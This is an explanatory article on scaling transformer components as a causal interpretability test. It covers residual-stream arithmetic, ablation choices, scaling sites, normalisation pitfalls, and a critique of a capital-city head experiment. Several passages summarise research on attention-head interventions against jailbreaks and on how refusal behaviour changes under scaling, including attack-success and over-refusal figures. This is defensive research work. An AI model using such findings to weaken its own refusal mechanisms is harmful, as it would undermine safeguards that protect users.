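# Scaling model components up or down as a causal test: method and pitfalls

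## How a transformer's output is built from its components

Component scaling is an experimental technique in interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. A researcher picks one part of a trained language model, multiplies that part's output (or the weights that produce it) by a fixed number, the scaling factor α, and measures how the model's behaviour changes. A factor of 1 leaves the model unchanged, 0 deletes the part's contribution, 2 doubles it, and a negative factor reverses it. A change in behaviour sometimes, but not always, means that the part controls that behaviour. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how the parts of a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current large language models, combine to produce an output.

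### From text to a running sum

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The prompt "The capital of Poland is" is about five tokens. A lookup table turns each token into an embedding, a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers. The model then keeps one vector per token position and repeatedly adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, the residual stream is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

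Attention layers and feed-forward layers alternate, each adding its output to the residual stream. An attention layer moves information between positions using several attention heads in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. One matrix turns the stream at the current position into a query vector, and two others turn the stream at that position and each earlier one into a key vector and a value vector. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, and the softmax function converts these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then uses these weights to average the value vectors and passes the result through the output projection, the matrix that maps it back to the size of the residual stream. At the word "is" in the example, a head might place most of its weight on "Poland" and so carry information about Poland to the position where the model must produce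 the next word.

An attention layer adds up a separate output from each head. Standard descriptions make the heads appear to mix, because they join the heads' results end to end and multiply them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that splitting this matrix into one block per head and summing the heads' outputs gives an identical result. Scaling a single head would make little sense if the heads' outputs could not be separated this way.

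A feed-forward layer, also called an MLP or FFN, processes each position separately. One matrix maps the residual stream to a wider vector, a nonlinear function acts on the entries, and the layer's output projection maps the result back to the stream's width. "Component" here means any part whose output is added to the residual stream, whether a single head, a whole attention layer or a feed-forward layer.

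One more operation sits in front of each component. Left alone, the stream's entries could grow or shrink without limit as outputs accumulate, so a normalisation layer first rescales the vector to a standard size. Early transformers normalised the output of each block, but modern ones consistently normalise the input, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain. Many current models use a version called RMSNorm. For a vector z with n entries it computes

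RMSNorm(z) = g ⊙ z / σ(z), where σ(z) = √((z₁² + z₂² + … + zₙ²) / n)

Here g is a learned vector of gains and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The older LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by g and adds a learned offset. Doubling every entry of z also doubles σ(z), so RMSNorm returns the same output. The normalised copy goes only to the component, so the stream itself keeps its original size.

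After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a list of scores called logits, which a softmax turns into probabilities for the next token.

These matrices and gains are the model's weights. Training adjusts them over many thousands of steps, and developers often save copies along the way. Each copy, called a checkpoint, can be run as a complete model.

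### What the factor does to the sum

Let r be the residual stream at the final position after the last layer, e the embedding it started from, and c₁ to cₘ the outputs that the components added at that position. Then

r = e + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ

Multiplying component k by α gives

r′ = e + c₁ + … + αcₖ + … + cₘ = r + (α − 1)cₖ

Multiplying cₖ by α changes that term of the sum and leaves the others unchanged. Setting α = 0.5 removes half of cₖ from the stream, and setting α = 3 adds two extra copies of it.

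The second equation describes the intervention but not its effects on later components. Each later component takes the altered stream as input and may produce a different output. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses terms from causal inference to separate these effects. The direct effect of a change is its effect on the logits when every other component keeps its normal output. The total effect also includes the effects of any changes in later components' outputs. Running a model with one component scaled measures the total effect. Scaling one component can also change the relative size of every other contribution, because σ in the normalisation layers depends on the whole sum.

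### Reading one component's contribution

The usual measure of a change in behaviour is the logit difference, the score of one answer token minus the score of a rival. For the prompt "The capital of Poland is", it could be logit(Warsaw) − logit(London), treating each name as a single token. A component that raises the logits of all city names equally doesn't change this difference, which is useful when studying how the model identifies Poland's capital rather than whether it predicts a city.

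Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer logit difference to probability, largely because it suits a model whose components' outputs are added together. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the difference between Warsaw's logit and London's can rise either because Warsaw's went up or because London's went down, and an intervention that only damages the model may lower London's. They therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

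Because the stream is a sum, one can also ask how much of a logit came from each term. Direct logit attribution reads a single component's output straight through the final layer. Writing u(Warsaw) for the unembedding column of that token, component k contributes

(g ⊙ cₖ) · u(Warsaw) / σ(r)

The divisor is the one from the model's normal run. McGrath and colleagues hold it fixed, and so does *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), because the contributions add up to the logit only if the divisor is fixed.

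Suppose a head contributes +3 to the Warsaw logit and +1 to the London logit. Its direct contribution to the logit difference is +2. Halving the head's output should lower the difference by 1, deleting it should lower the difference by 2, and doubling it should raise the difference by 2. Multiplying it by −1 should turn the +2 into −2, lowering the difference by 4. These predictions cover the direct effect with the divisor held fixed, and the results of a real scaling experiment can differ from all of them.

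### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution, and researchers disagree about what should replace it. Zero ablation replaces it with a vector of zeros, which is the same as setting α = 0. On the prompt "The capital of Poland is", the head's term drops out of the sum and the model finishes its computation without it.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over many prompts. The researcher would run "The capital of Peru is", "The capital of Japan is" and a few hundred similar prompts, average the head's output at the last position, and insert that average into the Poland run. This removes the information specific to Poland but keeps whatever the head contributes on every such prompt, such as the information that the answer is a city.

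Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its actual output on one other prompt, such as "The capital of France is". If the component carries the country's identity, the logits should shift towards Paris. A single replacement prompt can be unrepresentative, so McGrath and colleagues averaged the effects over 15 prompts.

The choice of replacement value determines what an ablation experiment tests. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across a set of prompts and preserve what is constant, while zero ablation deletes both. Nothing in training makes an output of zero mean "no information", and Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled for that reason. A head that always writes roughly the same large vector may look important under zero ablation and unimportant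 under mean ablation, and both results would be correct because the two methods test different things.

### Why observation is not enough

Researchers intervene on components because a normal run doesn't reveal which ones matter. Attention weights show which words a head draws on, but *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews why researchers lost confidence in them as a guide to a head's importance. Very different attention patterns yielded the same predictions, and deleting heads with high attention weights barely hurt performance, while some inconspicuous heads turned out to be essential. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a property in a model's activations, have a related limit. A probe that recovers "Poland" from the stream shows that the information is present but, as Ferrando and colleagues note, not that the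 model uses it.

A head's attention pattern can be a poor guide to its effect on the output. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene-expression data instead of text. He ranked its 324 heads by how well their attention matched known regulatory links between genes, then zeroed the top-ranked heads and measured how well the model predicted which genes respond when another gene is suppressed. Zeroing the top 50 lowered the score from 0.704 to 0.701, which was not a statistically significant drop. Zeroing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, which was significant. These differences are too small to show that the random heads are important, but they do show that the heads with a persuasive attention pattern had no special role in this task.

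In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained language models of up to a billion parameters with and without extra copying exercises. The exercises reliably increased the activity of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. But they did not consistently improve the models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which researchers usually attribute to these heads. Deleting the strongest induction heads caused the largest relative drop in this ability in the models trained only on natural text, so greater induction-head activity did not mean that a model depended more on those heads.

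Even direct logit attribution only describes an undisturbed run. McGrath and colleagues compared it with resample ablation for every attention and feed-forward layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on factual prompts. The two measures agreed poorly except in the late layers, and ablation usually lowered the favoured answer's logit less than attribution had implied, partly because later layers offset the loss (self-repair). Attribution can therefore give good reason to test a component, but an intervention is still needed to establish its causal effect.

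### Why use a factor other than zero

Most published results come from deleting components, which is already a test. Scaling a component by intermediate or larger factors also shows whether the behaviour changes with the strength of the intervention, or dose, as one would expect if the component were a working control and not just a part whose loss breaks something. Factors above 1 strengthen the component, which no ablation does. A factor of 0.9 also leaves the model close to its normal state, whereas Huang (2026) points out in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* that zeroing a head creates an activation the model never encountered in training.

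The Poland example comes from *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023). The researchers gave models a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for Poland's capital, so the answer in the prompt competed with the memorised one. Using direct logit attribution on 200 prompts, they found a head in Pythia-1.4b that favoured the memorised answer, and they multiplied its value vectors by a range of factors. The best factor was −0.7, which they would not have tested if they had only tried deleting the head. Across 62,992 prompts, it raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 26% to 86.2% and cut memorised answers from 43% to 4%.

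That is a large effect for one head out of 384, but turning the same head up increased memorised answers only from 43% to 50%. On CounterFact, a dataset of facts from many domains, the same settings lowered both kinds of answer and produced more invalid ones, which looks more like damage to the model than control over its answers. Yu and colleagues caution that this head may do more than promote memorised capitals, and that other heads may promote them too.

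Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, used graded factors to check a deletion result. They looked for heads that link a cultural item, such as the Holi festival, to the associated identity. They first picked out heads by their attention patterns, but treated these as only correlational candidates. Blocking the attention from the identity to the item weakened the link by 9 to 23% across eight models. They then varied α from 0 to 3, applying it only to the part of each head's output that depended on the blocked connection. The link strengthened steadily with α in four models and levelled off in two. In both versions of Llama-3.1-8B it dropped substantially at α = 3, and in one of them it fell below its normal strength. Blocking alone would not have shown that the models respond differently to amplification.

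Scaling a component by a nonzero factor can also have little effect even when deleting it has a large one. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) scaled selected heads by 0.5, 1.5 and 2 and measured compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Compliance changed weakly and inconsistently, even for heads whose complete removal reduced it considerably. One cannot therefore estimate the effect of deletion by halving a component and extrapolating, or assume that scaling a component will control a behaviour gradually because deleting it changes that behaviour.

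Huang ranks causal claims from weakest to strongest: correlation, the ability to decode some information from a component, an effect of intervening on it, a causal contribution specific to the behaviour, and an account of the component's role in the mechanism. If multiplying a head's output by 0.5 shrinks the model's preference for Warsaw, that establishes an effect of intervening. The claim that the head controls the model's choice of capital belongs to a higher level. Researchers who repeat the test on successive checkpoints to find out when a component acquired its role need the stronger claim to hold at each one. A change under scaling may show that the component controls the behaviour, or only that the model reacts to having one of its summands resized.

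## Where the factor is applied and what it multiplies

The equation r′ = r + (α − 1)cₖ assumes that the factor α multiplies the component's finished output, cₖ. Researchers may instead apply α elsewhere in the code, such as to the value vectors, a weight matrix or the output of a whole layer, and the effect depends on where they apply it. At some points the component's output scales in proportion to α, while at others α changes what the component computes or, in several widely used models, has no effect when positive.

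### Values and the output projection

For one attention head at one position, let a₁ to aₙ be the attention weights on the positions it reads, v₁ to vₙ the value vectors there, and W the head's block of the output projection. The head adds

c = W(a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ)

to the residual stream. Multiplying every value vector by α gives αc, and so does multiplying the bracketed average or W. Yu and colleagues' factor of −0.7 on a head's value vectors therefore did the same as a factor of −0.7 on its output. Scaling the values and W together gives α²c. An intended 0.5 becomes 0.25, and an intended −1 becomes 1, which changes nothing.

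The two factors can also cancel. Scaling the values by α and the output projection W by 1/α leaves the head's output unchanged. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) lists several such pairs of matrices, including queries with keys. The size of a head's value matrix is therefore, by itself, a poor measure of how strongly the head writes. Training can also rescale weights in these ways, which complicates comparisons between checkpoints. An easy way to test scaling code is to apply both factors and check that the logits match the normal run up to rounding error.

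Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, apply one factor to several heads at once. They choose the heads whose outputs point most nearly in the direction of a vector for some concept, such as "French". Their intervention, SAMI (Scalar Attention Module Intervention), replaces the usual update of the residual stream in a layer with

r_out = r_in + Σ(other heads) cₕ + α Σ(chosen heads) cₕ + m

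where m is the feed-forward layer's output. Su and colleagues note that multiplying the matching weights in the output projection by α has the same effect. With α = −1 on five "French" heads in Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small chat model from Google, the share of French questions that the model answered in French fell from 85.35% to 1.66%.

Some models add biases, which are constant vectors, after matrix multiplications, and scaling at different sites then has different effects. Suppose each value vector is Vx + b, where x is the head's input at that position. Multiplying the matrix V by α leaves b unchanged. Because the attention weights sum to 1, the head still adds the constant Wb, where W is its output matrix, even when α = 0. Multiplying the finished value vectors by α scales both Vx and b. The output projection may also have a bias, which belongs to the whole layer rather than to any one head.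 Scaling the layer's output scales this bias, but scaling the projection matrix doesn't. The OLMo models avoid the problem because they have no biases.

Many recent models also use grouped-query attention, in which heads share value vectors to save memory. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 has eight heads per layer but only four sets of keys and values, according to Google DeepMind's report *Gemma 2* (2024), so a factor on one value projection scales two heads. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it scales five heads. Scaling a single head in these models requires a factor on its averaged values or on its own block of the output projection. In the cancellation test, as Kim explains, α on a shared value projection cancels only if every output block in the group gets 1/α.

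### Queries and keys

A factor on the queries multiplies the head's attention scores before the softmax. The head then reads the same value vectors in different proportions. Suppose a head at the last word of "The capital of Poland is" gives scores of 2 to "Poland", 1 to "capital" and 0 to "The", and ignore the other positions. The attention weights would be:

| α on the queries | "Poland" | "capital" | "The" |
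|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

When a head's queries are scaled, larger factors concentrate its attention on the highest-scoring position and smaller ones spread it out. At a factor of 0, the head still writes the average of the value vectors. A factor of −1 makes it read mostly from the lowest-scoring position, which is different from reversing its output. Scaling the keys has the same effect as scaling the queries, and scaling both by α multiplies the scores by α². If a behaviour changes under any of these interventions, the result is evidence about where the head reads from, but only weak evidence about how much the model depends on the head's output.

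Query and key biases again need the same factor as their matrices, or the attention scores will not all be multiplied by α. Rotary position embeddings, which many models use to encode word order, do not affect this because they only rotate the queries and keys.

Gemma 2 passes each attention score s through 50·tanh(s/50), which keeps it between −50 and 50. Small scores barely change, but a score of 40 becomes 33.2, and doubling the original score to 80 gives only 46.1. The model caps its final logits at 30 in the same way. A component that adds 5 to a raw logit of 20 raises the capped logit by only about 3, so a linear change in the residual stream can look like diminishing returns in the logit difference. Measuring the logits before the cap avoids this distortion.

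### Feed-forward layers

The output projection of a feed-forward layer is linear, and a factor there multiplies the layer's output by α (apart from any output bias). The earlier matrices need more care. Many current models use a gated layer, in which two matrices read the same input x:

output = W₂[Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)]

Swish(z) is z multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with z. For a fixed gate, the output is linear in W_up, so scaling this matrix by α multiplies the output by α. A factor on W_gate is applied before Swish, which is nonlinear, so its effect depends on the gate input. Doubling the gate input from 1 to 2 raises Swish from 0.73 to 1.76, which is 2.4 times as much, while doubling it from −1 to −2 moves Swish from −0.27 to −0.24, slightly closer to zero. Some hidden units therefore more than double while others shrink, which changes the direction of the layer's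 output as well as its length.

In older, ungated layers that use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, multiplying the input matrix by a positive α still multiplies the layer's output by α, but this doesn't hold for the smoother GELU. Scaling a gated layer's input vector also has a nonlinear effect on its output, because it scales both the gate and the up projection.

The table below compares the sites. The last column applies when the model normalises the result of the scaled operation before using it.

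| Where α is applied | Effect on the component | Effect if the model then normalises the result |
|---|---|---|
| One head's values or its output-projection block | Multiplies the head's output by α | Changes the head's share of the layer's output |
| Both of these | Multiplies the head's output by α² | Changes the head's share, with α² for α |
| Queries or keys | Multiplies attention scores by α | None for α > 0, if each head has its own normalisation |
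| A whole attention layer's output | Multiplies every head's output by α | None for α > 0 |
| Feed-forward output projection, or up projection of a gated layer | Multiplies the layer's output by α | None for α > 0 |
| Gate projection, or input matrix before a GELU | Changes the direction and length of the output | Changes the direction only |
| A slice of the attention layer's finished output | Changes part of every head's contribution | Also rescales the remaining channels |

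### When normalisation cancels the factor

OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, normalises each layer's output instead of its input. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, give the attention step as

h = x + RMSNorm(Attention(x))

and normalise the feed-forward output in the same way, a change they made for training stability. Gemma 2 normalises both the input and the output of every attention and feed-forward layer.

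RMSNorm ignores the length of its input, so RMSNorm(αy) = RMSNorm(y) for every positive α. If a researcher scales a whole layer's output by 0.5 or 2 before this step, the model returns the same logits. A factor of 0 still deletes the layer, and a negative factor flips the sign of the normalized output without changing its size. Implementations add a tiny constant to the divisor, so the cancellation fails for extremely small factors. A graded experiment would find that deleting the layer matters but scaling it by a positive factor does not. This apparent threshold in the model's behaviour results from where α is applied.

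When only one head is scaled, normalisation cancels only part of the change, because it acts on the sum of all the heads. Suppose one head's output has length 3, the other heads' combined output has length 4, and the two are perpendicular, so the total length is 5. Suppose also that normalisation restores the total to 5, ignoring the learned gains. Doubling the head gives lengths of 6 and 4, which normalisation shrinks to 4.16 and 2.77. The head has grown by 39% instead of 100%, and the other heads' output has shrunk by 31%. Deleting the head makes the others' output grow from 4 to 5. In both cases, a change in behaviour could come from the change to the head or from the change to the others.

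The head's length in this example never exceeds 5, however large α becomes. This may explain why Su and colleagues could amplify concepts in Gemma-2-2B-IT by a factor of 10,000 and still get readable text. With the "San Francisco" heads amplified, the model wrote readable sentences about Californian cities, although it kept repeating San Francisco. If the factor acted on the output projection, the later normalisation would have removed nearly all of the extra length and left a layer output that consisted almost entirely of the chosen heads. The same factor applied after normalisation would have swamped the residual stream. Su and colleagues describe SAMI both as a factor on what each head adds to the stream and as a factor on the projection weights, but in Gemma 2 these are different interventions.

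Ignoring output normalisation also distorts estimates of what each head contributes. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) checks whether the heads' separate contributions reconstruct the total, which would give a ratio of 1. For the OLMo models, the ratio was 3.05 without the normalisation step and 0.9999 with it. For Llama 3.1, which normalises only inputs, the ratio was 1.0008 without correction.

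The remedy is to apply α after the normalisation. For a whole layer, this means scaling the normalised vector before the model adds it to the stream, or multiplying the normalisation layer's gains g by α. For one head, let y be the layer's summed output in the normal run and c the head's contribution to y. The head's share of what reaches the stream is then g ⊙ c / σ(y), and adding (α − 1) times this vector to the stream scales the head's share without changing those of the other heads.

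Normalisation can also cancel a factor applied to queries or keys. OLMo 2 applies RMSNorm to both before computing the attention scores, a step known as QK-norm, which keeps the scores from growing too large during training. In the OLMo 2 source code in vLLM, a library for running language models, the query normalisation covers all the heads' queries joined together. A positive factor on the whole layer's queries therefore cancels, but a factor on one head's queries cancels only partly. In the 7-billion-parameter model, which has 32 heads per layer, multiplying one head's queries by 10 would multiply its scores by about 4.9 and roughly halve the scores of the other 31, assuming the queries all start at equal size, so an experiment meant to sharpen one head's attention would also make the other heads' attention more diffuse.

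Other models normalise each head separately. The blog post *qk norm* quotes code from Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Hunyuan A13B in which normalisation would cancel a positive factor on a single head's queries or keys. DeepSeek V3 compresses the queries with one matrix, normalises the result, and then expands it with a second matrix, so the normalisation cancels a factor on the first matrix but not one on the second. Gemma 2 caps its scores and has no QK-norm, but Gemma 3 replaced the cap with QK-norm, so the same scaling code could sharpen attention in Gemma 2 and have no effect in Gemma 3.

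Code can differ from its description, so it helps to read both. In vLLM's OLMo 2 file, the comments describe a block that normalises its inputs, but the code passes the unnormalised stream to the attention layer and normalises the layer's output.

### A slice of the finished attention output

Write z = (z₁, z₂, …, z_H) for the heads' averaged values joined end to end, and W₁ to W_H for the heads' blocks of the output projection. The layer's output is

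y = W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + … + W_H z_H

To scale head k, a researcher must multiply zₖ by α before the projection. Each entry yᵢ of the attention layer's output is the sum of row i of W₁ times z₁, row i of W₂ times z₂, and so on through every head. If a hook (a function that changes an activation while the model runs) multiplies the k-th slice of y instead, it scales a few entries of every head's contribution. Setting α to zero there removes those entries and leaves most of head k's contribution in place.

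The mistake is easy to miss in GPT-2 small because its 12 heads produce 64 numbers each, or 768 in total, and its residual stream also has 768 entries. The slices therefore fit, and the code runs without raising an error. The mismatch is visible in the smallest Gemma 2, where eight heads of 256 numbers make 2,048 and the residual stream has 2,304 entries. Huang found the mistaken hook in existing code, and the ranking of heads it produced in GPT-2 small was almost unrelated to the correct one.

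Two of the automated tests that Huang runs before any experiment would catch the misplaced hook. One checks that the hook zeroes the requested head's slice of the projection's input and leaves every other channel unchanged. The other applies the misplaced hook and checks that the logits change although the projection's input does not.

### One factor per head or one per channel

A single factor changes the length of a head's output or reverses it, but keeps it on the same line. Some methods give each channel (each entry of zₖ) its own factor. If a head's averaged values are (2, 1), a factor of 2 gives (4, 2), which points the same way. Factors of 2 and 0.5 give (4, 0.5), which points in a different direction, so the head writes different content. Output normalisation removes changes in length but not in direction, so unequal channel factors can still have an effect where a single factor on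 the whole layer would cancel out.

*ASGUARD* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) trains such channel factors as a defence against jailbreaks that rephrase a harmful request in the past tense. It multiplies zₖ entry by entry by a vector s before the output projection. Multiplying the matching rows or columns of the projection weights by the entries of s gives the same result with no extra computation at inference. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing the heads the paper links to the jailbreak lowered its success rate from 42% to 29%, and the trained factors alone lowered it to 13%.

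The larger effect is weaker evidence about what those heads normally do. Park and colleagues trained the factors to produce refusals, and because each channel had its own factor, training could turn a head's output towards refusal whatever the head did before. Refusals on a test of harmless requests that look harmful rose from 28.9% to 66.2%, compared with 34.7% when the heads were zeroed. In Gemma-2-9B-it, the trained factors also cut the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 72.2 to 50.3. To use the method as a defence, Park and colleagues had to fine-tune the model further, and they then removed the factors.

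A less obvious weakness of channel factors as a test of a component is that their effect depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. If we mix a head's channels with any invertible matrix M and undo the mixing in the output projection with M⁻¹, the model computes exactly what it did before. Kim's rescaling of values against the output projection is the special case where M is a single number. Multiplying all the channels by one scalar α has the same effect before and after the mixing, but multiplying them by different factors generally doesn't.

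Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ATTENTIONSWITCH*, compared the two kinds of scaling directly. Their jailbreak defence picks 20% of a model's heads and computes a positive factor for each at every position of the prompt. They trained one version with a single factor per head and another with one per channel, then averaged the results over five models:

| | One factor per head | One factor per channel |
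|---|---|---|
| Attacks rejected | 96.57% | 96.21% |
| Ordinary requests answered | 97.68% | 95.88% |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking requests refused | 10.08% | 12.72% |

Changing only the length of head outputs rejected about as many attacks, with somewhat less damage elsewhere. The undefended models rejected 71% on average. But Obidov and colleagues' method computes the factor from the head's own query vector instead of using a fixed α, so it can turn the same head up on one prompt and down on another. When they trained fixed factors instead, rejections fell to 82.87%. Much of the defence's success depends on when it scales a head, which an experiment with one constant factor does not test.

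### Positions, weight edits and hooks

Multiplying weights by α changes the component at every position of every prompt, including the tokens the model generates. The exception is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its feed-forward layers, or experts, so scaling one expert affects only the tokens sent to it. A hook on the matching activation can reproduce a weight edit exactly, but it can also act on selected positions only.

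In the Poland example, an early head might add information about the country at the word "Poland", and a later head might move it to "is". Scaling the early head only at the last position would barely affect this route, so the researcher might wrongly conclude that the head doesn't contribute to the answer. Scaling it at every position would capture this effect, along with the effects of anything else the head does. Restricting α to the last position is better for measuring what a head writes directly into the prediction.

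Position matters differently for value vectors, because a head reads values from one position and writes its output at another. Multiplying all the values by α multiplies the head's output by α everywhere. Multiplying only the value vector at "is" changes one term of the average that the head writes there and leaves the contribution from "Poland" unchanged. Scaling the head's output at the last position therefore requires multiplying the average rather than the last value vector.

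Studies also differ in which token positions they scale. Park and colleagues apply their factors at all positions, whereas Obidov and colleagues scale heads only while the model processes the prompt. Scaling only the prompt still affects the answer, because the model stores the keys and values it computed for the prompt and uses them to generate each new token. Two experiments with the same head and α can therefore give different results if one stops scaling at the end of the prompt and the other continues.

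## From a scaling effect to a claim of control

Suppose a researcher has applied α in the right place and found that halving one head's output makes a model answer "London" more often and "Warsaw" less often. The claim that this head controls the model's choice of capital rests on five premises:

1. The intervention directly changed this component's contribution and nothing else.
2. The behaviour moved.
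3. It moved more than it would under an equal disturbance elsewhere in the model.
4. The model's other behaviour stayed put.
5. The factor kept the model in a range where it normally works.

Therefore the component controls the behaviour.

Each premise rules out another explanation of the result, though together they do not strictly prove the conclusion. If premise 1 is false, the cause may be a misplaced hook that altered every head. If premise 3 is false, the two answers may be so close that any disturbance of that size would change which one the model chooses. If premise 4 is false, the head may supply something every answer needs, such as the information that the prompt is a question. If premise 5 is false, the scaling factor may create activations that never occur in ordinary use, so the result is weak evidence about how the model normally chooses.

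Researchers often leave such assumptions unstated. *Position* (2026) lists three that underlie activation patching (replacing an activation with one from another run): the chosen components account for every causal pathway, the intervention does not activate dormant pathways, and the metric reflects the property of interest. Scaling experiments depend on the last two just as much.

### What "controls" can mean

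A component contributes to a behaviour if its output pushes the behaviour one way in a normal run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as necessary if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Researchers test necessity by ablation, and sufficiency by copying the component's activation into a run whose prompt lacks the relevant information. A component is usable as a control knob if changing α moves the behaviour predictably in both directions and leaves most other things alone.

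A component can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose two heads can each supply "Warsaw" unaided, which Heimersheim and Nanda compare to an OR gate. Deleting either head alone leaves the answer intact, so neither is necessary, though both may contribute. If the model needs both heads, as in an AND gate, deleting either one destroys the answer, but restoring only one in a run about another country doesn't bring it back, so each is necessary but neither is sufficient. Sufficiency is also weaker in practice than its definition suggests. Restoring a late head can bring back "Warsaw" even though the head could not have produced it alone, because the activation copied from a normal run depends on the outputs of every earlier component that fed the head.

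An intervention can control a model's output without acting through the mechanism the model normally uses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a case where researchers edited activations along a direction made of two parts. One part tracked the concept of interest but had no connection to the output, and the other affected the output but was normally dormant. The edit transferred a signal between them and changed the answer by a route the model had not been using. Multiplying a head's output by a single factor can't mix directions in this way, but it can still make later components do something they don't normally do.

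*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusals to show what can be concluded from an intervention. If changing some activations makes a model refuse, we can conclude that intervening on them changes refusals under the tested conditions, but not that they are the refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work on new jailbreaks.

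### The capital-city experiment

Yu and colleagues' experiment on capital cities is an early example of the whole inference, from finding a head to claiming control. They paired each of 248 countries with the capitals of the others, which gave 62,992 prompts. Each prompt stated a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the country's capital in a question-and-answer format. The model replied in a full sentence, which they counted as in-context if it contained London and as memorised if it contained Warsaw. Each country appears in about 250 prompts, so the test covers only 248 memorised facts.

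To find the relevant heads in Pythia-1.4b, they sampled 200 prompts, 100 where the model had given the in-context answer and 100 where it had given the memorised one. The prompts were spread evenly from rarely to frequently mentioned names. For each of the 384 heads, they used direct logit attribution to compute its contribution to the Warsaw logit minus its contribution to the London logit. The heads' roles varied between batches of prompts, but a few heads consistently raised one city's logit relative to the other's.

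They then multiplied the value vectors of these candidates by a range of factors on the same 200 prompts, and kept the head and factor that changed the most answers in the intended direction. This gave them a "memory head", head 7 in layer 15 (written 15.7), with a factor of −0.7, and an "in-context head" in layer 19, which the paper numbers inconsistently as 4, 12 or 14.

On the full set of prompts, reversing the memory head raised in-context answers from 26% to 86.2% (the abstract gives 88%) and lowered memorised answers from 43% to 4%. The other interventions had much smaller effects. Turning the in-context head up raised in-context answers by 12 percentage points and lowered memorised ones by about 20. Turning the memory head up raised memorised answers only to 50%.

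That last comparison is less lopsided than it looks, because the two changes differed in size. Multiplying the head's output by 1.5, the upward factor given in the appendix, adds half a copy of it, while multiplying by −0.7 removes 1.7 copies. But Yu and colleagues chose 1.5 because it worked best of the upward factors they tried, so a larger one would probably not have helped.

### How far the premises hold

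The intervention meets premise 1 if Yu and colleagues scaled the values at every position. They don't say so, but a later team that compared their results with similar work inferred that they did. The answers clearly changed, and the tuning prompts made up only 0.3% of the test set, although the test set reused the same countries and wording.

It is less clear which behaviour the intervention changed. Before it, about 31% of the replies fell into neither class, and most of these repeated the country's name, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". Afterwards, only about 10% fell into neither class. So about 21 of the 60 points that in-context answers gained came, on balance, from replies that had not contained the memorised capital.

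The number of replies that opened with "The capital of", the country's name and "is" also rose, from 7,961 to 57,440, or from 13% to 91% of all prompts. Of these 57,440, 92% gave the in-context city, and they account for nearly all of the 86.2%. Reversing the head therefore made the model restate the sentence from its prompt, and a model that has just copied "The capital of Poland is" may well copy "London" next. Yu and colleagues similarly suggest that turning the head down may help the model attend to the prompt and copy from it.

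This matters because the wording around an answer can change which answer a model gives. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the behavioural part of the study on 31 models, without scaling any heads. It confirmed that larger models rely more on memorised capitals, but it also found that phrasing had a large effect. Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital on 0% of prompts in the original question format and on 95% when the question was replaced by "Of course, the capital of Poland is". In the Pythia models, the largest change from rephrasing was 90 percentage points. A cleaner test of head 15.7 would hold the opening words of the reply constant and compare the logits of the two cities with and without the scaling factor.

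On premise 3, Yu and colleagues report no comparison with random heads at the same factor or with controls matched for the size of the disturbance. In another sample, they found that head 11.11, also multiplied by −0.7, had a similar effect, but they left it out of the main results because its weights were harder to interpret. Head 15.7 is therefore not the only head whose reversal produces in-context answers, and the experiment doesn't show how many others would do the same.

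The best evidence on premise 4 comes from CounterFact, where a typical prompt is "Apple A5 is developed by Google. Apple A5 is created by". Yu and colleagues applied the same heads and factors there without further tuning. Reversing head 15.7 made both in-context and memorised answers rarer and invalid answers more common, so the factor had effects outside the behaviour it was meant to control. If the head governed the general choice between memory and prompt, in-context answers should have increased again. If it dealt only with geography, as the place names they decoded from its weights suggest, questions about computer chips should have been largely unaffected.

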